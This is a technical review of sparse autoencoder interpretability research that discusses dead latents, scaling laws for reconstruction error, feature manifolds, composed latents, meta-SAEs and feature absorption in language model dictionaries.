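A concept might lack a latent because it was rare in the SAE's training data, or because it was rare in Claude's and Claude represents it only weakly. The SAEs learned from a mixture of text very similar to Claude's training data, so it is unclear which explanation is right. One could test this by training SAEs on the same model with text in which some rare concepts are much more common.

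### Live and dead latents

The rule depends on the number of live latents, so dead latents limit coverage. The largest Claude dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones.

The training budget may have contributed to this. Templeton and colleagues found that, as compute grows, the best number of latents increases somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, and they used this analysis to set the length of their largest run. A larger dictionary trained this way gets fewer tokens per latent, although a dictionary that reaches rarer concepts probably needs more data. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples of its concept, the data must grow in proportion to the number of latents.

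The figures also depend on the definition of "dead". The researchers counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 100 million would not fire in about nine out of ten such samples, so some of the latents counted as dead may just fire very rarely.

Large dictionaries do not always have so many dead latents. A month before the Claude results, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported less than 1 per cent dead with a similar training method, which the team had used on smaller models with up to several million latents. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) attribute the low dead share of their GPT-4 dictionary, 7 per cent of 16 million latents, to two measures. They used an auxiliary loss to train dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error, and they started the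 encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder, so that each latent at first responds to the direction it adds.

The share of dead latents also depends on sparsity, meaning how many latents are active per input. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained much smaller SAEs for medical search on embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. In SAEs with 9,216 latents trained on embeddings from a Gemini model, 29 per cent of latents were dead when 64 were active per text, 14 per cent when 128 were active and 4 per cent when 256 were. The auxiliary loss reduced the dead share to 0.4 per cent with 64 active latents and to about 2 per cent with 128. A small dictionary can therefore have a larger share of dead latents than one with 16 million.

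The auxiliary loss worked less well in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025). Dead latents took much longer to revive in sparser SAEs, especially those with large dictionaries, and in some SAEs not all of them revived. In the sparsest SAEs, a larger dictionary had no measurable effect on the error, possibly because so many of the extra latents were dead.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with synthetic data, describes dead latents as wasted capacity. But a low share of dead latents shows only that training used the dictionary. Shi and colleagues note that further evidence is needed to show that the live latents match the model's features. For example, ten latents that split up one common feature would all count as live.

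*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (2025). Each SAE has about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and the millions in the title are the total over many layers and positions in the network. The same concept can have a latent in every layer, so the total doesn't show how many different concepts the release covers. The paper reports reconstruction quality but not how many latents are live.

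That count would help explain one of the paper's results. On the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, the dictionaries of 65,000 latents preserved the model's predictions less consistently than those of 16,000, even with the same number of latents active. The paper suggests that the larger dictionaries had split stable features into less consistent pieces. Dead or undertrained latents could have the same effect.

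The comparison of open SAE releases lists dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to 256,000 latents, far smaller than those for Claude and GPT-4. Templeton and colleagues did not test the frequency rule at this scale, but if it holds, a dictionary with 65,000 live latents would mostly miss concepts that occur less than once in 65,000 tokens, including many place names.

### Scaling laws for reconstruction error

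Reconstruction error changes more predictably than coverage. Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and fitted one formula for the error as a function of the dictionary size $m$ and the number of active latents $k$. With their constants rounded, it is

$$L(m,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,m^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The error $L$ is the share of variance that the SAE fails to explain. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second is a floor that doesn't depend on dictionary size. The formula gives these values:

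| Dictionary size | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last two rows extrapolate beyond the sizes used in the fit. At the smallest size in the table, activating four times as many latents lowers the error about as much as making the dictionary eight times larger. The formula applies only while $k$ is much smaller than the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number.

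Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor at first, but the fit was much better with one. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which is very hard to model with a sparse dictionary. The floor can't be an absolute limit, though, because an SAE with unlimited latents could have one for every possible activation and reconstruct each input perfectly with a single active latent. Gao and colleagues use this example to show that lower error doesn't always mean a better dictionary, since such a dictionary would be useless and reveal no structure in the activations.

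Larger dictionaries also need more training data. The number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as $m^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $m^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, so ten times as many latents needed four to four and a half times as many tokens. Templeton and colleagues expected faster growth, in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues say that the trend must end eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens per latent would approach zero.

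With the number of active latents fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. Even a dictionary of 16 million latents left out much of what GPT-4 uses. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

A smooth decline in error doesn't show how many new features the extra latents capture. The error could fall because the latents steadily capture new features or because they cover old ones more and more finely.

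### Dividing latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath constructed a model in which both can happen. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) adapts an earlier theory of how neural networks improve with size, and treats SAE training as the division of $m$ latents among features. Feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs and receives $m_i$ latents, and $L_i(m_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it is present. Training then has to solve

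$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\,L_i(m_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i m_i = m$$

The total loss splits into separate terms like this only if each latent fires for one feature alone and different features occupy perpendicular parts of activation space. The researchers acknowledge that real SAEs violate both conditions to some extent, so the model is a simplification.

The simplest case is a discrete feature, which is either absent or present at strength 1. When it is present, the loss on it is 1 without a latent. One latent reconstructs it exactly, leaving only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and more latents make no difference. A latent for feature $i$ therefore lowers the total loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$. This reduction is largest for the most common features, so the $m$ most common ones get one latent each and the rest get none, which matches the main pattern in the Claude dictionaries.

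It also produces a scaling law if feature frequency falls with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The loss that a larger dictionary could still remove comes from the features without a latent, and their combined frequency falls as $m^{-\alpha}$. In this case, a smooth decline in error does reflect a steady supply of new features.

Other features are continuous. For example, the day of the week can be a position on a circle in activation space. Michaud and colleagues call such multi-dimensional features feature manifolds. Extra latents can keep improving the reconstruction of a manifold. They model the loss on a feature with $m_i$ latents as $L_i(m_i) = m_i^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is small, each additional latent reduces the loss only a little, but the loss keeps falling as many more are added.

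In the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the total loss. One more latent must therefore lower the loss by the same amount wherever it goes, which means that $\beta\,p_i\,m_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is equal for all features that have latents. Solving for $m_i$ gives

$$m_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

More common features get more latents. Let $D$ be the frequency rank of the feature whose share is about one latent. Rarer features get none, so $D$ is also the number of features discovered.

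If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the shares fall slowly with rank. Most latents then go to the many rarer features, so the number of features found, $D$, grows roughly in proportion to the dictionary size $m$. The error falls as $m^{-\alpha}$, as it does with discrete features.

If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ stays finite however many features there are. Each common feature keeps a nearly fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows, so $m_i \approx c\,m\,i^{-\gamma}$ for some constant $c$. Setting this equal to 1 gives the last feature discovered:

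$$D \approx (c\,m)^{1/\gamma} \propto m^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

Because the exponent is below 1, the number of features discovered grows more slowly than the number of latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the exponent is $1.25/1.5$, or about 0.83. Ten times as many latents give only about 6.8 times as many features, and a thousand times as many give about 316 times as many. In a very large dictionary, the most common feature alone takes about 18 per cent of the latents. Reconstruction error still falls as a power of the dictionary size, $m^{-\beta}$, so the error curve can look normal.

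In a numerical simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single continuous feature was enough to cause this. They made the most common feature continuous and all the others discrete, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, only 3 million features got a latent in a simulated dictionary of 100 million. The other 97 million latents went to the continuous feature, because each still lowered the loss by more than a latent for the most common feature still without one would have.

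### How latents tile a manifold

The simulation assumes that an SAE can keep improving its reconstruction of a continuous feature by using more latents. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle, one pointing in each direction along two perpendicular axes. With 8 or 24 latents, the SAE covered the circle with shorter arcs, each with its own latent, in a pattern called tiling. Each increase lowered the loss slightly, and the improvement stopped only after dozens of latents.

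The L1 penalty accounts for at least part of the improvement, because one latent in the direction of an activation incurs a smaller penalty than two that add up to it. The penalty also makes a dictionary split "animal" into separate latents for dogs and cats. A circle can be split in the same way, but it has no natural number of parts at which to stop. K-means centroids can divide a continuous range in much the same way.

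Higher-dimensional spheres allowed much more tiling. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss fell with a $\beta$ of roughly 0.05, and at least 10,000 latents could go to one sphere before the loss levelled off. However, all these shapes were hollow, with every point at the same distance from the centre, whereas real features also vary in strength. When the researchers let the distance vary between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs stopped tiling and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. JumpReLU SAEs behaved the same way.

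The encoder's fixed threshold may explain this. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires on points at distance 1 if they lie within about 26 degrees of its direction. At distance 2 it fires within about 63 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never fires. The latent therefore can't select the same narrow arc at every distance. Michaud and colleagues think the experiment with varying distance is probably the strongest argument that manifolds do not disrupt SAE scaling in practice.

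That argument may not extend to TopK SAEs, which have no fixed threshold. Doubling an activation's length doubles all the values that TopK ranks, so their order stays the same. A TopK SAE could therefore tile a feature by angle at every strength, but the experiments with varying distance did not include one.

### Tiling in language models

Whether real SAEs waste latents like this depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and neither is known for a language model. Michaud and colleagues give rough estimates but leave the question open.

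One estimate comes from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. When the researchers sorted latents by how often they fire, the frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 in two of these SAEs. They take this to imply an $\alpha$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their model, frequency falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so these slopes would imply a negative $\alpha$, between about −0.43 and −0.26. Any positive $\beta$ exceeds a negative $\alpha$, which would place the SAEs in the regime where discovery keeps up. Both readings assume that each latent corresponds to one feature, which would be false if latents were tiling manifolds, so the estimate can't settle the matter.

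Another estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses the rate at which language models improve with size. If that rate reflects how common different features are, $\alpha$ lies somewhere between 0.07 and 0.34. The formula for $D$ shows how much this would matter if all features were as easy to tile as the hollow spheres:

| $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Growth in features for ten times the latents |
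| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 4.1 times |
| 0.34 | 0.05 | 6.1 times |
| 0.07 | 0.05 | 9.6 times |

At the low end of this range, the effect would be hard to notice over a single tenfold increase.

The researchers also looked for direct signs of tiling. If many latents cover one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions should be close together. In the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined, few latents had a very near neighbour, though some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the dictionary they checked, which had about 262,000 latents, those neighbours were all dead. Many of the live latents in these pairs fired on single digits or letters, and the researchers wonder whether the SAE had begun to tile a manifold there before training eliminated one latent of each pair. SAEs for the vision network Inception v1 had many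 more near neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to prevent.

Later work makes the shortage of near neighbours less reassuring. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B for concepts such as days of the week, years, colours and temperatures. When they moved activations gradually from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's outputs changed smoothly, so the continuous structure affects what the model does.

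An SAE can represent a manifold by capture, shattering or dilution. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole manifold, and their activation strengths vary with position on it. In shattering, different regions have nearly separate sets of latents. In dilution, many redundant latents overlap, and no small group is enough to span the manifold. On synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, a dictionary of 512 latents moved from shattering through capture to dilution as the number of active latents (L0) increased, and capture was best at an L0 of about four. L0 can therefore change how an SAE represents a manifold even when dictionary size is fixed.

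The SAEs trained on Llama were of five types and had 8 or 16 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. The analysis covered those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. None of the types achieved capture on average. The explained variance kept rising long after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Individual latents covered particular regions of the manifold. When the concept was calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that respond to the last digit, firing on one year in every ten, and others that carry information about the decade.

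Latents that represented the same manifold often had dissimilar decoder directions. For colours, days and temperatures, measures based on which latents fire together grouped the right latents, but decoder similarity did not. The Gemma Scope dictionaries could therefore contain a lot of tiling even though few of their latents have near neighbours in decoder direction.

This shows that real SAEs spread continuous features over more latents than necessary, including when the features vary in strength. It is weaker evidence that rare concepts lose their latents as a result. Showing that would require counting the latents on each of the same manifolds as dictionary size increases, and checking which rare concepts are missing at each size.

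Reconstruction error gives indirect evidence about which concepts get a latent. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate scaling law to each of the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied from layer to layer, and the geometry of the activations predicted this variation better than layer depth did. They also trained SAEs on 150 synthetic manifolds, independently varying curvature and intrinsic dimension (the number of dimensions along which a manifold varies locally). Intrinsic dimension determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error was left at the largest size.

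These results fit the allocation model's account of tiling, in which the shape of the manifolds sets the rate of improvement. But most Gemma layers had SAEs of only two sizes, so each layer's rate is estimated from little data. The intrinsic dimension of a whole layer is also ambiguous. It could be high because the layer contains complex manifolds, or because many separate features are active at once and each varies in strength.

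## Latents that combine several concepts

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary combine concepts that a smaller dictionary represents separately, rather than standing for finer or rarer concepts. The sparsity penalty favours such combinations, whether or not the network uses them.

### Colours and shapes

Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents coloured shapes. It has one direction for each of three colours (red, green and blue) and one for each of three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, while a dictionary of nine can have one for each pair, such as "blue square". Both reconstruct a blue square exactly, the first with two active latents and the second with one.

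As with "animal" and "dog", using one latent along the sum of two perpendicular directions, instead of one for each, lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. Training therefore favors the nine latents over the six, although the nine contain no additional information.

A dictionary can use almost any number of extra latents to represent combinations of concepts. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if the dictionary represents them separately and 100 if it represents each combination. Adding ten textures raises these numbers to 30 and 1,000.

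A simple encoder is enough to pick out a combination. Let blue be the direction (1, 0) and square the direction (0, 1), and let some inputs contain only one of them. Three latents with a ReLU can compute the following:

| Activation | Blue only: $x_1 - x_2$ | Square only: $x_2 - x_1$ | Blue square: $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

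This works only while the strengths stay fixed. If blue appears alone at strength 2, the "blue square" latent fires too, because $2 + 0 - 1 = 1$. Letting the strengths vary also stopped SAEs from covering a circle with ever shorter arcs.

Combinations can also take latents away from rare concepts. Suppose two common features have a latent each, and the dictionary has one latent left. Using it for their combination lowers the loss by $(2-\sqrt{2})\lambda$, about $0.59\lambda$, each time both are present at strength 1. Using it for a rare third feature removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of $\lambda$ each time that feature is present. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the reductions are about 0.059 and 0.9, so using the latent for the combination lowers the average loss more if the combination is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature. Demian Till made the general argument on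 LessWrong, which prompted Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) to look for the effect in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*.

Their network had only two dimensions, so they could plot everything it stored. There were four features in two pairs, and each input contained one feature from each pair. The network stored the two features in each pair at opposite ends of one axis. The SAEs mostly learned directions along the diagonals, halfway between the axes. Each diagonal direction stands for a combination of two features, one from each pair. When the two features in an input always had the same strength, only one of the five SAEs had a latent for any individual feature. When the strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned combinations almost every time.

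Readers objected that the equal-strength data lay entirely on the diagonals. A network whose real features were the diagonals would have produced the same activations, so no method could have recovered the features the researchers intended. One of the researchers agreed. The result with independent strengths is less open to this objection because the activations fill a square evenly. For strengths between 0 and 1, the average L1 penalty is 1 with latents along the axes and about 0.94 with latents along the diagonals, so the penalty alone favors combinations.

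### "The" in physics text

In one of the larger dictionaries that Bricken and colleagues trained, more than a hundred latents respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. Such latents often appear through feature splitting, as the "P" latents did. A separate latent for "die" in German text is easy to understand, because the word is an article in German but has to do with death or dice in English, and a language model should keep the two apart. It is less obvious why a model would need to represent "the" differently in physics and in mathematics.

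The L1 penalty could have produced these latents by merging a feature for "the" with a feature for physics, as it merges blue and square. If so, a better method might recover the separate features from the same network. Alternatively, the network itself may represent the combination. Bricken and colleagues believe it does to some extent, because combinations allow sharper predictions.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, uses an example with coloured shapes from a 1989 paper by Thorpe to show what a network can gain from having a unit for each combination of concepts. He calls this a local code, and calls a code with separate units for colour and shape compositional. Suppose a neuron in the next layer should fire for black circles and white triangles, but not for black triangles or white circles. With a local code, it only needs positive weights on the units for black circles and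 white triangles, but with a compositional code, no weighted sum works. Each object's score is then a colour weight plus a shape weight, so the two objects that should trigger the neuron have the same total score as the two that should not, and no threshold can have the first two above it and the others below.

The same limitation applies to next-token prediction. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, features add to the score of each possible next token. If "the" and physics were separate features, a physics context would raise the score of "Lagrangian" by the same amount after "the" as after "of" or "very". A single feature for "the" in physics contexts can raise that score only after "the".

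This explains why the network might use combinations, but it doesn't show that the network uses the combination a particular latent represents. The latent for "the" in machine learning text raises the probability of "dataset", but so would a latent that the penalty had merged, because its direction would be the sum of a "the" direction and a machine learning direction and would have the effects of both. A better test would compare the narrow latent's effects with the effects of that sum. If they differed, and the difference improved prediction, that would be evidence that the network uses the combination.

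Activations can contain a direction for a general concept even if no single unit represents it. Olah gives the example of a local code that has units for red circles, red squares and red triangles but none for red. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could still detect red objects by adding up those three units.

### Meta-SAEs

To take apart the latents that had matched several from a smaller dictionary during stitching, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. It approximates each direction $d_i$ as

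$$d_i \approx \sum_j c_{ij}\, m_j$$

where the $m_j$ are the directions of the meta-latents and only a few of the strengths $c_{ij}$ are above zero.

The data came from their GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents. This is a small training set for an SAE, so they went through it 2,000 times. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with an average of four active per latent, and it explained 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. These are three of the decompositions:

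| Latent | Active meta-latents |
| --- | --- |
| Albert Einstein | scientists and their work; fame; astronomy and space; German; electricity; an initial capital E |
| Rugby | playing sports; an initial R; Ireland; leagues in sport; actions and activities in general |
| Android (the phone software) | operating systems; mobile phones; cities in California |

Most of the parts make sense, and some concern spelling rather than meaning. To test whether this holds more widely, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe each latent from the texts that activate it, and then each meta-latent from the latents that use it. They then gave the model the descriptions of the meta-latents active on one latent and had it choose that latent's description out of five. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of a random sample of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

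The test is fairly easy. The four wrong answers described randomly chosen latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often be enough to rule them out. Telling Einstein from Max Planck, another famous German physicist, would be harder. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of the meta-latents were also based partly on the latent being tested, so they may have contained some information about the right answer.

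The researchers also compared the meta-latents with the latents of an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar size and found many close matches. When they replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from an ordinary dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE's reconstructions became only slightly worse. Directions from a small dictionary can therefore be used as components of a large dictionary's latents.

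The 55 per cent is far above chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5 per cent of another random direction. But the unexplained 45 per cent is still large. If the decoder directions have length 1 and average to about zero, the unexplained part of a direction is typically about two-thirds as long as the direction itself.

Some of that remainder may be specific to Einstein. "Scientist", "famous" and "German" also fit Planck, so a latent that fires only on Einstein might have a component that isn't a mixture of general concepts. The remainder might also contain other general concepts that didn't fit into about four meta-latents, or noise from training the original SAE. The size of the remainder doesn't distinguish these cases. One could add the remainder back to GPT-2's activations and see whether it changes predictions about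 Einstein in particular.

Even a perfect decomposition would not settle whether the network combines a general "the" feature with contexts or has a separate "the" feature for each context. Bricken and colleagues expect features with similar effects to lie close together. If they do, a hundred separate features for "the" would share a large common component, and a meta-SAE would find it even if the network had no general "the" feature. The meta-latents are not necessarily atomic either, because they come from another sparse dictionary, whose size the researchers also had to choose, and training can merge concepts there too.

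Leask and colleagues conclude that latents in larger dictionaries are often not atomic. They say that their methods do not identify the atomic units or the right dictionary size, and that they did not study very large SAEs such as those for Claude.

### When a combination saves bits

If sparsity always favours combinations, deciding which ones should have their own latent requires another criterion. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes description length, the number of bits needed to communicate which latents are active and how strongly. The same measure can guide the choice of dictionary size.

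They work through the case of two features, A and B, that are each either present or absent. A dictionary with two latents represents both at once by activating both. A dictionary with three has one latent for A alone, one for B alone and one for A and B together, so at most one is active. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of inputs that contain each feature, and $p_{AB}$ the share that contains both. The average numbers of active latents are

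$$L0_{\text{two}} = p_A + p_B, \qquad L0_{\text{three}} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

The dictionary with the combination is therefore sparser whenever A and B ever occur together. For description length, one needs the entropy of a latent that is active on a share $p$ of inputs. This is the average number of bits an efficient code needs to say whether the latent is active:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

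Ayonrinde and colleagues add up the entropies of the latents:

$$DL_{\text{two}} = H(p_A) + H(p_B)$$

$$DL_{\text{three}} = H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$$

Suppose each feature is present on 10 per cent of inputs. The results for a weak and a strong correlation are:

| Correlation | Inputs with both | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
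| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.200 | 0.181 | 0.938 | 0.947 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 0.200 | 0.118 | 0.938 | 0.669 |

Combining the concepts gives a sparser code in both rows, but a shorter description only in the second, where it saves more than a quarter of the bits. The two dictionaries have equal description lengths at a correlation of about 0.16.

The difference depends on describing each latent separately. A code that described all the latents jointly would need the same number of bits for both dictionaries, because each state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other. Ayonrinde and colleagues keep the latents separate because a person should be able to understand one latent without checking the others.

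By this criterion, "the" in physics probably shouldn't get its own latent, because "the" is common in all kinds of English text and its correlation with physics should be weak. But the calculation uses only how often the features occur, so the result would be the same even if the network relied on the combination to predict "Lagrangian". Description length is a reasonable way to choose between two descriptions of the same activations, but it can't be used to determine which features the network computes with.

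### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that combined latents are a sign of dictionaries that are too small or too sparse, and that suitable larger ones separate them again. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. Every representation $f(x)$ is exactly a sum of feature directions:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

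The columns of $A$ are $M$ directions, and the code $z(x)$ has at most $K$ positive entries. The directions must also be different enough for $f(x)$ to determine the code.

Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of this kind can describe every representation exactly with fewer than $K$ active features. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ active features on some inputs, and one with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the original dictionary in a different order. Features are atomic if they belong to this unique, efficient dictionary. A feature can therefore be atomic even if its direction can be written as a sum of others, which is the property a meta-SAE tests for.

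The nine colour-and-shape latents describe every object exactly with one active latent instead of two. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires features to occur in every combination of $K$ and at richly varying strengths. If the amounts of blue and square vary independently, blue squares fill part of a plane, and a single "blue square" latent can reconstruct only those on one line. If the strengths are fixed, all blue squares are the same point, so one latent can reconstruct them all. The theorem therefore doesn't cover features that are simply on or off, where the case for combinations is strongest. The two features of Ayonrinde and colleagues are excluded for the same reason.

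Peng and colleagues also prove that a dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents finds the most common atomic features, provided it has the right sparsity and its error is close to the lowest possible. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, with the most common feature first, a dictionary of $m$ latents recovers every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. A feature must be common compared with everything that has no room in the dictionary. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with rank as $i^{-1.5}$, the number of features it covers grows only as the cube root of $m$, so a dictionary needs eight times as many latents to double it. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than that.

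The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will reappear in all larger ones, that SAEs trained on different texts will share latents for features that are common in both, and that a large enough dictionary will have latents for both general and specific concepts. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest.

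About 70 per cent of the directions in the dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Comparing latents by their activations instead gave 60 per cent for the Gemini model and 66 per cent for the other. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero. On labelled hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, latents matched concepts best, on average, in dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents, at every level of the hierarchies.

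These results are consistent with the stitching experiments, in which many latents in large dictionaries had no match in smaller ones. Peng and colleagues instead measured how many latents of a small dictionary survive in larger ones. A larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add many others.

A match also doesn't show that a latent is atomic. They counted two directions as matching when their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. A latent that combines blue and square equally has a similarity of 0.71 with a latent for blue alone, so it could count as "persistent" even if the larger dictionary had split it into separate latents for blue and square. They also report other thresholds, but persistence at any of them is only indirect evidence of atomicity.

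Peng and colleagues propose a "molecular" model of these combinations, in which a molecule is a learned direction that mixes several atomic ones. Suppose the atomic features are "pet", "dog" and "cat", and every pet is either a dog or a cat. With one latent for the whole family, an SAE learns mostly the "pet" direction with a little of the other two. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn each feature separately, so one latent again fires on all pets.

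They illustrate this with a latent from the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 that fires on the word "transform", the Transformers films and toys, and electrical transformers. The largest dictionary has separate latents for these. But the researchers used the latents of the largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so they could not find molecules there. A measurement that doesn't treat those latents as atoms gives better evidence. For latents that respond to words starting with "a" and a particular second letter, or to similar prefixes, the median cosine similarity was 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 and 0.008 in the one of 131,072. This drop suggests that the latents in the largest dictionary no longer share a common component, which should have kept them similar.

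The number of active latents doubled between those two dictionaries, from 64 to 128, so size may not be the cause. Another of their experiments suggests that sparsity matters more. As the Gemini dictionaries grew, the best latent for words starting with "a" got worse at detecting them, then recovered. When the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active latents as the largest, the dip disappeared.

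The loss functions help to explain this. With fixed strengths, the L1 penalty is smaller for one "pet plus dog" latent than for separate "pet" and "dog" latents, however large the dictionary is, so adding latents does not remove the incentive to combine concepts. TopK adds no penalty for a second active latent within its limit. If the limit is too low for the number of features present, the autoencoder can represent them all only by combining some. A larger dictionary then has room for more combinations, while a higher limit reduces the need for them.

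Peng and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, where latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lie close to one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They suggest that all three contain a shared San Francisco component because the sparsity penalty was too high. They did not test this on Claude, and their experiments cover only vectors for whole texts, not a language model's per-token activations. The GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues decomposed was also trained with an L1 penalty, and had about 42 latents active per token. If the molecular model is right, the latents in a GPT-2 dictionary of the same size with more latents active per token should have fewer shared parts, so a meta-SAE should explain less of their decoder directions.

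## How general latents fail at large and small sizes

A dictionary can have a latent for a general concept and still represent that concept wrongly. In a large dictionary, the general latent may fail to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers, a failure called feature absorption. In a small dictionary, it may mix in part of another concept that has no latent of its own, a failure called feature hedging. Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption, so a general concept may be misrepresented at every size.

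### Feature absorption

Suppose a general feature is present on 20 per cent of inputs and a specific one on 5 per cent, always together with the general one. For example, the general feature might be "starts with S" and the specific one the word "short". If each feature has a latent that fires whenever the feature is present, an average of 0.25 latents are active per input. But the specific latent could also add both directions, with the general latent staying off whenever the specific one fires. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the general latent now fires on 15 per cent of inputs and the specific one on 5 per cent, so the average falls to 0.20.

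Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that the L1 penalty favours it. Let $f_1$ be the general direction and $f_2$ the specific one, perpendicular and of length 1, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The two latents have these directions:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
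| Specific | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

When both features are present at strength 1, the general latent fires at $1-\delta$ and the specific one at 1. The reconstruction doesn't depend on $\delta$:

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

But the total strength falls from 2 to $2-\delta$. With the frequencies above, the average L1 penalty is proportional to $0.25 - 0.05\,\delta$, so every increase in $\delta$ lowers the training loss until absorption is complete.

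In this proof, the specific latent's decoder direction can grow longer than 1, which many SAEs don't allow. If its length stays at 1, the latent has to fire at strength $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ instead. The total is then $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls as $\delta$ rises, but only from 2 to 1.41.

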